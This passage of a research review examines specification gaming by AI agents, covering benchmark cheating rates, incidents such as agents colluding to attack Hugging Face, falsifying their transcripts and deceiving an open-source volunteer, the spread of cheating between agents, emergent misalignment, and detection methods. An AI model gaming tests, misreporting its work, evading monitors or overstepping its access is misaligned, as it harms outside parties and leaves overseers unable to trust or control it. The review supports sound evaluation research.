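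| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be sure of individually, but all 13 models are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance. Thaman attributes the increases to agents turning to exploits when honest work becomes complicated compared with the shortcut. The median honest solution took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. But the harder tasks also had tighter limits on time and memory, so agents may have been responding to those limits as well as to the complexity.

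When Thaman linked tasks into sequences, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth task. This was also the first task where the agent could not check its own result, because the grader used hidden data or took its own measurements. Either the longer sequence or the inability to check could have caused the increase.

Restricting access to files and checking each step more strictly reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. If the agents had needed the exploits to finish their tasks, the success rate should have fallen much further. Most of the exploits therefore seem to have saved effort on tasks the agents could do honestly.

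### Large differences between current models

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of newer models, in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, released within a week of each other, had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent.

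Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, at the other end of the ranking, Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Four models with downloadable parameters cheated between 16.6 and 44.1 percent of the time.

In these results, newer models cheated less often than older ones in at least two cases. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. All the Gemini 4 models cheated in less than 20 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so that difference may reflect size as well as age. The estimates are also imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

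Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than gaming a test. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is specification gaming because the agent met the literal request, but it involves disregard for other people's property as much as dishonesty about a score.

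### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in several of these studies, and its results vary enormously.

| Test | What counts | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | 13% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | 13% |
| SWE Atlas TW | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation | 4% |
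| UK government cybersecurity tests | Runs with attempted cheating | 13% |

The first four rows come from Luo and colleagues, who used the same definition and judging procedure throughout, so the difference between 68 and 4 percent must come from the tasks and the conditions of the runs. SWE-Bench Pro often left a finished solution in the project history, and the other benchmarks offered fewer such opportunities. The last row comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In the same tests, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 7.8 percent, and every model tried to cheat at least sometimes.

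Forkast, a news site, reports that METR, in its own tests, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Rankings of models on two sets of tasks can therefore agree even when the cheating rates on those sets are far apart.

Models may also game tests more often when they can see how they are scored. In 2025, METR found that o3 gamed 30.4 percent of its attempts at the AI research problems in RE-Bench but only 0.7 percent of its attempts at HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, METR suggested that one reason could be that agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. An agent that can read the scoring code knows what to fake and can check whether the fake works before submitting. But the two sets of tasks also differ in subject and design, so visibility may explain only part of the difference.

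An agent's instructions and the behaviour of other agents can also change how often it games its tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), six models worked in groups that kept a shared record of submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, even though they rarely did so when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

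Vaid's agents also kept cheating on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A model may therefore cheat far more often in a team than when tested alone.

The studies would report different rates even for identical behaviour because they use different denominators and count different things. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks once each and passes 40. It cheats in 10 of the passing runs and tries to cheat in 5 of the failed ones. Luo and colleagues judge only passing runs, so their method would give a rate of 25 percent. Across all runs, a study would report 15 percent if it counted all attempts to cheat and 10 percent if it counted only successful ones. Thaman's rules also flag an agent for reading the grader's files, whether or not it uses them. SpecBench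 doesn't judge the agent's conduct.

Developers' choices also affect how often a model games its tests, largely regardless of its strength. Developers decide which tasks a model trains on, how accurate the rewards are, and whether to penalise shortcuts. Opus 4.5 and o3's differing results on Thaman's benchmark suggest that two models of similar ability can game their tests at very different rates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cluster at the low end in Gray Swan's tests, which could also reflect what those companies train for, although the tests don't separate the effects of training and strength.

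### How capability could increase gaming

Some exploits require skill. In one Terminal-Bench attempt that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent was supposed to derive an answer from an image, and the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent added an invented constant to a calculation, and its only justification was that the result then began with those characters. An agent has to understand both the calculation and the check to do this. The smallest models that Beigi and colleagues trained could rarely explain how a wrong program might pass a test, and they seldom gamed the tests.

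Among the matched SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the newer models exploited dozens that their predecessors hadn't, which fits this account. This is the strongest evidence from released models that exploitation can spread to new tasks as models advance. But copying a fix from the project history takes little skill, and Opus 4.7 could already do it. The rise in exploitation from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore reflect a greater willingness to look for answers, or easier access to them, more than a new ability.

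As agents improve, users give them larger and harder jobs. Every model on Thaman's benchmark gamed more when the honest work became harder, and the worst gaps in SpecBench grew with the size of the program. A stronger model might game less on any given task but just as often in actual use, because its tasks are harder. A fixed benchmark would miss this because its tasks don't get harder as models improve.

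### How capability could reduce gaming

A stronger model can often do the intended work with less effort, so it has less reason to take a shortcut. It may also be better at working out what the user wants. Weco's researchers interpret their results this way, arguing that stronger models recognise the general design behind the visible tests and rely less on narrow fixes. Knowing the aim also helped one model in Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles.

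Some gaming may happen because models misunderstand what is allowed. In Thaman's study, many agents that used exploits described the shortcut in their written reasoning as ordinary efficiency. One agent reasoned that checking a folder of precomputed summaries would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. A person given the same task might think the same, though a model with better judgement might realise that the folder belonged to the grader. Axios reported that in the British cybersecurity tests, models that had cheated described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. They might have misjudged the rules or been unwilling to admit breaking them.

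The newest models provide the best evidence for this view. GPT-6 Astra had 92 legitimate passes on SWE-Bench Pro and no confirmed violations, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 31 legitimate passes on the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Capable agents can evidently score well with little detected gaming, although these counts exclude any violations the judges missed.

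Ability alone doesn't explain the decline, however. Fable 5 gamed 25 tasks that the older Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation, so being able to do the work honestly was not enough to prevent cheating. Fable 5.1 failed 12 of the matched tasks that Fable 5 had gamed. If greater skill had made shortcuts unnecessary, Fable 5.1 should have passed those tasks honestly. A change in its training or its access to the answers better explains these failures.

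Both arguments about capability can be right at different stages. Suppose a shortcut always takes 2 steps, and an agent uses the shortcut if it can find one and would need more than 20 steps to do the work honestly. The figures below are invented.

| Agent and task | Honest steps | Finds the shortcut? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, original task | 40 | No | Honest attempt |
| Better agent, original task | 30 | Yes | Shortcut |
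| Strong agent, original task | 15 | Yes | Honest solution |
| Strong agent, harder task | 35 | Yes | Shortcut |

Gaming on the original task rises and then falls as agents improve, much as it did on SWE-Bench Pro. The strong agent games the task again when the work gets harder. Training could raise or lower the 20-step threshold, and blocking the shortcut would stop agents from taking it.

Evaluators could test this explanation by giving each generation of models the same access and adjusting the tasks so that the honest work takes each model about the same effort. If newer models still gamed less, they would have become less inclined to take shortcuts. If the difference disappeared, their lower rates on older tests would mostly reflect how easy those tests had become. None of these studies made that comparison.

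## Does gaming do more harm as agents grow more capable?

The harm that gaming does depends partly on what the agent can affect. The boat in CoastRunners could only go round in circles inside a game. An agent that can use the internet and find security flaws can harm people who have nothing to do with its task. During 2026, agents trying to pass tests went from finding leaked answers to breaking into another company's computers.

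### From an answer key to an outside service

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and decoded the answer key on two of the 1,266 tasks in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model made hundreds of failed searches, processing about 30 million tokens on one question, before it began to suspect that the question came from a test. It then went through known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, found an encrypted copy of the answers online and decoded them. On one task it checked the answer with an ordinary search, and on the other it submitted the answer without checking it. It tried the same approach on 16 more tasks but failed for technical reasons.

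The only harm was to the benchmark score, and it was small. When Anthropic searched the runs that used several agents at once, it flagged 11 unintended solutions. It reran those tasks with the leaked answers blocked, and the model still solved 8 of them, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic doesn't treat the behaviour as a safety failure because it had placed no limits on the search. That seems fair, since the agent used only public material. But recognising a benchmark from the style of a question took considerable skill, and a weaker agent would probably have kept searching or given up.

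In another case, a model went beyond public material and tried to break into the systems of its evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model's task was to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network, but AISI had set it up wrongly, so no solution existed. After repeated attempts to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI concedes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

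Across the models it tested, AISI found no clear link between capability and how often a model tried to cheat. But it argues that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began on July 8, 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and blocked internet access except for a service that let agents install software. Many agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they were supposed to exploit gave them no way into the software.

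Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

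OpenAI (2026) first explained the agents' attack on another company as an attempt to steal the test solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They didn't submit the codes because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly, and they attacked the company to get around that check. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the codes would have passed.

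According to OpenAI's final technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible before it knew whose model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

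OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded the software service and it crashed. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a day before the events that led to the attack.

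OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 4 percent of them. A low exploit rate would have offered little reassurance, because the agents pooled what they learned. METR's investigators think the agents together reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. The earlier formula for expected harm works badly when the harm in each case depends on how many other agents are helping.

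The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. METR's team found actions that an agent had disguised in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, and all of these actions were apparently small tests. This is the closest real example so far of the behaviour Wang and Huang conjectured, in which a capable agent puts effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

### Deceiving people to solve a puzzle

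On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access allowed and the developers' filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

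In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteers, invented several online identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledges that in several instances, only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

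### Does gaming lead to other misconduct?

In these incidents, agents did harm while trying to pass a test. Learning to game tests might also make a model behave worse when there is no test to pass. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The researchers gave the models hints about how to cheat, then tested them in other situations.

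*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises results in which models that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training leads to broad misconduct that nobody trained for. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

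The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour spreads much less. This may be because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training doesn't reward it for breaking rules. Researchers don't yet understand the effect well.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then measured ten kinds of misconduct, including blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system and framing a colleague for a financial offence. Misconduct rose as the models cheated more, and the runs that learned to cheat had average misconduct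 scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

The researchers also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. A model's stated attitude to gaming may therefore be a poor guide to how gaming will affect its other behaviour.

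Not every replication found such a strong effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, found low rates of misconduct with wide margins of error, and couldn't tell whether inoculation prompting helped. Inoculation prompting may also hide some misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misconduct that appears only in particular contexts, so a model may look well behaved on standard tests.

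None of these studies compared weaker and stronger models, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of capability. If more capable models learn to game flawed training tasks more often, as Beigi and colleagues found, they may also be more exposed to these side effects. The Hugging Face attack may be an example. OpenAI trained its internal prototype during a period when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and Rogero argues that this training rewarded them for finding exploits together. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because METR's investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training.

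### How cheating passes between agents

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. Vaid studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the predictions and analyses before each experiment. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it, and told them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

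After a teammate's cheat was accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 7 percent when they worked alone and 4 percent when they saw only honest work. The accepted cheat seems to have worked partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

That still left most agents copying the cheat, probably because it also gave them a method that worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the shared record went on to cheat. Catching a cheat may therefore do little good if other agents can still read it.

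Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent cheated if the record marked it as accepted. In groups with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

The effect depends heavily on the model. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts in which it saw an accepted cheat. In some tests, the habit of cheating also carried over little or not at all. Of the new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent of agents that had never seen a cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

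A second experiment found a much smaller effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three and gave them tasks they couldn't pass honestly. The researchers added a fourth member that they controlled to each team. When this teammate stayed silent, 62.9 percent of agents cheated. The share rose to 66.2 percent when the teammate admitted to cheating and fell to 55.7 percent when it described reporting the problem honestly.

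The difference was small partly because four of the seven models had almost no room to change. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in nearly every attempt. Among the other three, the average rate was 80 percent with a silent teammate, 88 percent with a cheating one and 64 percent with an honest one. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed most, from 78 percent with a silent teammate to 98 percent with a cheating one and 45 percent with an honest one. The teammate also described its cheat in a short message, whereas Vaid's agents could read working code that the system had accepted. Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the ordinary agents, though few of them posted anything for the others to read.

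Together, the two experiments suggest that cheating spreads most easily when agents can see each other's work and that work has passed a faulty check. Teams of coding agents that share a repository often work under those conditions. But in most of Vaid's experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, and every problem in both studies had a test that honest code would fail. In practice, the amount of spread would depend on how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work and how often other agents see it.

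### How much the incidents prove

All four incidents occurred during tests, and the tests had features that made trouble more likely.

| Incident | Could the agent solve the task honestly? | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp answers | Yes, but with great difficulty | Web search without restrictions |
| Outside service | No | Agent could reach the internet |
| Hugging Face | Often not | Filters off, internet blocked |
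| Open-source project | Yes, but some prompts implied otherwise | Filters off, internet allowed |

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen approaches that nobody authorised. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix, because those companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

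Mitchell's point better explains how the agents were able to do harm than why they chose their target. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test software, and METR's investigators found that the agents recognised Hugging Face as out of bounds. In AISI's test, some agents acted against outsiders even when they had the information to solve the task properly. But Mitchell is right that people set the conditions. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and it admits it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

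The public doesn't get models with these filters removed, and OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack. A coding assistant in an ordinary office is therefore probably less dangerous than these incidents suggest. The incidents are more relevant to AI companies and evaluators, who regularly run their strongest models with fewer safeguards.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to show off the models' power. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the company announced the break-in before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI.

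A more serious objection is that dramatic cases attract more attention than uneventful runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 influential studies and rated the evidence on reward hacking only "weakly plausible". It cited low base rates and artificial settings, and noted that influential studies are more likely to report striking results. The review covered models released up to mid-2025, before any of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that gaming can do real damage outside a laboratory, but one attack isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

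The incidents do support the narrower conclusion that capability raises the worst harm gaming can do. An agent that can't find unknown security flaws can't break into a well-defended company to improve its score, however inclined it is to cheat. A list of incidents can't show whether the average harm is rising.

### What would show a trend

Evaluators would need to run successive models on the same tasks with the same access, and record both the number of gaming cases and the severity of each. The invented figures below illustrate why both matter. Each case of gaming that stays within the task counts as 1 hour of repair work, each case of interference with the evaluator's systems as 10 hours, and each attack on an outsider as 500 hours.

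| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gaming within the task | 100 | 40 |
| Interference with the evaluator's systems | 5 | 10 |
| Attacks on outsiders | 0 | 2 |
| Total harm | 150 hours | 1,140 hours |

The newer model games half as often as the older one but does more than seven times as much harm. Two runs account for almost all of that harm, and without them the total would be 140 hours, slightly less than for the older model. The older model made no attacks, but this does not prove that it was safer. If 1,000 independent runs contain no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is above the newer model's rate of 0.2 percent.

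AISI's 122 runs come closest to such a comparison. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. Even these figures are hard to interpret, because some prompts were faulty and the runs weren't independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Since serious cases are rare, milder incidents may reveal a trend sooner. Agents at OpenAI were exchanging messages and trying to get around network limits for two months before the Hugging Face attack. Such attempts are probably common enough to compare how often different models make them, if developers let someone count them. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for incidents similar to the attack, which would show how often they had happened before.

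Evidence from ordinary use also matters, because tests with the filters off can't show what happens to customers. Transluce's study of real coding sessions found severe cases in nearly 2 percent of transcripts. If researchers repeated it for each new generation of models, with the same definition of "severe" and similar kinds of work, they could see whether that share was growing. They would also need to record how much damage each case did and whether the user noticed, since either could change while the share stayed the same.

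## Which methods detect specification gaming, and how well?

The measured exploit rate depends on the detector as well as the agent. A detector can miss gaming or flag honest behaviour, and a change in how often it makes either error can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building tests in which gaming leaves unmistakable evidence. Others run ordinary tests and examine what the agent did.

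### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

If a task has no honest solution, any pass is a sign of gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real projects with many files. A language model alters the tests so that they contradict the task's written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected the correct answer, 2, might be changed to expect 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers for the same input. The agent is told not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so the ideal score is zero.

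The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the project's official fix and on the unrepaired code. They discarded a task if either the fix or the unrepaired code passed its altered tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. They had no standard solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, so they couldn't check those.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time.

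GPT-5 gamed up to 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with looser instructions and 1 percent with the strictest. Letting the agent hand a faulty task to a human lowered its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent.

A high score doesn't show how often an agent would game a task it could do honestly. Agents gamed the impossible tasks more when the original task was easy, whereas in Thaman's study harder work led to more shortcuts. An impossible task has no honest solution to give up on, so difficulty may only make the exploit harder to build. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), who built the similar benchmark *EvilGenie*, add that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a user would want, even when the instructions forbid it, and that counting only passes misses agents that try to cheat and fail.

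### Shortcuts that record their own use

Another approach leaves the honest solution in place and adds a shortcut that the researchers can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 text games, including Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. The agent can browse a small set of files while it plays. In single-player games, these may include the solution, or game code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, they may include the opponent's private instructions, or a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees.

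Software around the game checks whether each action, given the observation before it, triggers a planted exploit, so nobody has to judge the transcript. The researchers counted a run as positive if the agent triggered an exploit in any of its three games. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of runs were positive, with rates from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

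The record shows what the agent did but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, or that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. In Tower of Hanoi, the planted bug lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which a confused player might try anyway. Some of the 34.8 percent average rate for bugs, the highest of the four exploits, may therefore reflect poor play. Repeated use is better evidence of intent. In sequences of ten Wordle games, models that had read the solution file once almost always read it again.

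*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's official solution and tests into a folder called "admin", and a monitoring program logs any access to them. The researchers ran five models with different amounts of warning.

| Model | No warning | Warned not to use unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
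|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The rates without a warning are hard to interpret because nothing in the folder's notice forbids reading the files. It only describes them as reference solutions and tests used to validate the tasks. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The middle column measures gaming better because those agents had been told to avoid unintended solutions.

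The researchers call their rates a lower bound because the monitoring program misses exploits that don't involve the folder. But the rates are a lower bound only if every access to the folder counts as gaming, which is debatable even when agents are explicitly told not to read it. One GLM-5.2 agent given that instruction ran the solution file, reasoning that running a file might not count as reading it.

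### Shortcuts in the data

In machine learning, an agent can game a task without touching the tests or finding a hidden file. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tables of numbers and asked them to build models that predict a target value. The agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test set that contained a shortcut. A second test set, which they never saw, lacked the shortcut.

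In one task, each row belongs to an "entity", such as a person or a device, and the target is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measurements and β contains their weights, so a model can learn the first term from the measurements. The second term, bₑ, is a fixed offset for entity e that is unrelated to the measurements. Suppose the targets were electricity bills and the entities were households. A model could learn how a bill depends on the size of the house, or it could look up what the same household paid before. Looking up past bills works well on the public test set, which contains the same households as the training data, but fails on the hidden set, where every household is new.

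In a second task, the training data includes deliberately planted near-copies of the public test rows. In a third, the labels are assigned by coin flip, so the expected accuracy without cheating is at most 50 percent.

Two language-model judges classified the runs of seven agents and, on average, labeled 57.1 percent of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the entity task, 72.5 percent on the near-copies and 16.3 percent on the coin flips. On the first two tasks, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for runs labeled as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their labels.

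Prasad and colleagues define hacking broadly enough to include ordinary optimisation that ends up relying on the shortcut. Data scientists often average past results for the same entity, and the sample log in the agents' instructions includes the entry "try target mean by group". An agent told only to minimise error could reasonably have used that method. In half the runs, the prompt also warned against such shortcuts, and the hacking rate was 54.0 percent instead of 60.2. The lower figure is better evidence of gaming because those agents had been warned.

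Like the held-out gap in *SpecBench*, the gap between public and hidden scores is useful whatever the agent intended.

### Why one planted test isn't enough

Which model games most often can depend on the shortcut a benchmark offers. When Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of the models they tested on other benchmarks, the models gamed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed most often on the command-line tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench.

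*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims for broader coverage, with ten categories of work. In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

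GPT-6 Astra didn't cheat in the software category, which fits its zero violations on SWE-Bench Pro. But it cheated in 90 percent of runs in mathematical research and in every run in a category of tedious calculations. A developer who planted shortcuts only in programming tasks would have missed this cheating. The harness also affected the measured rate. Excluding the flattery category, Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate was 41.6 percent in its developer's harness and 96.6 percent in a general one.

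The rates reflect a model's ability as well as its propensity to game the specification. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and acted on fewer of the ones they found. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities.

### How CAISI reviews transcripts

Planted shortcuts can't reveal how an agent behaved on benchmarks without them. For those, somebody has to examine the transcripts, and there are usually too many for people to read. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a tool that uses language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it works:

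1. Evaluators write a rubric for the benchmark. It lists known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category for anything unexpected.
2. The tool combines the rubric with the full transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution.
3. Three reviewer models read this material. Each lists any cheating it finds, gives a confidence from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and cites the relevant messages.
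4. The tool combines the reviewers' scores. CAISI's published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI would report a case if the reviewers gave it confidences of 9, 6 and 1 (an average of 5.3), but not if they gave it 9, 3 and 1 (an average of 4.3). Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can discard a subtle exploit that only one reviewer understood.

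CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. People can dismiss false alarms and improve the rubric, but they can't learn from cases that no reviewer flagged. Disagreements between reviewers helped identify unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on security challenges, where they had often mistaken a legitimate solution for an unintended one.

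The tool found few successful cases of specification gaming in CAISI's own evaluations. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by looking up a solution online, and one in which o3 did. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two by finding newer versions of the code. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the hidden answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. CAISI had people confirm the successful cases but warns that the tool may have missed others.

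### Scale AI's sequence of judges

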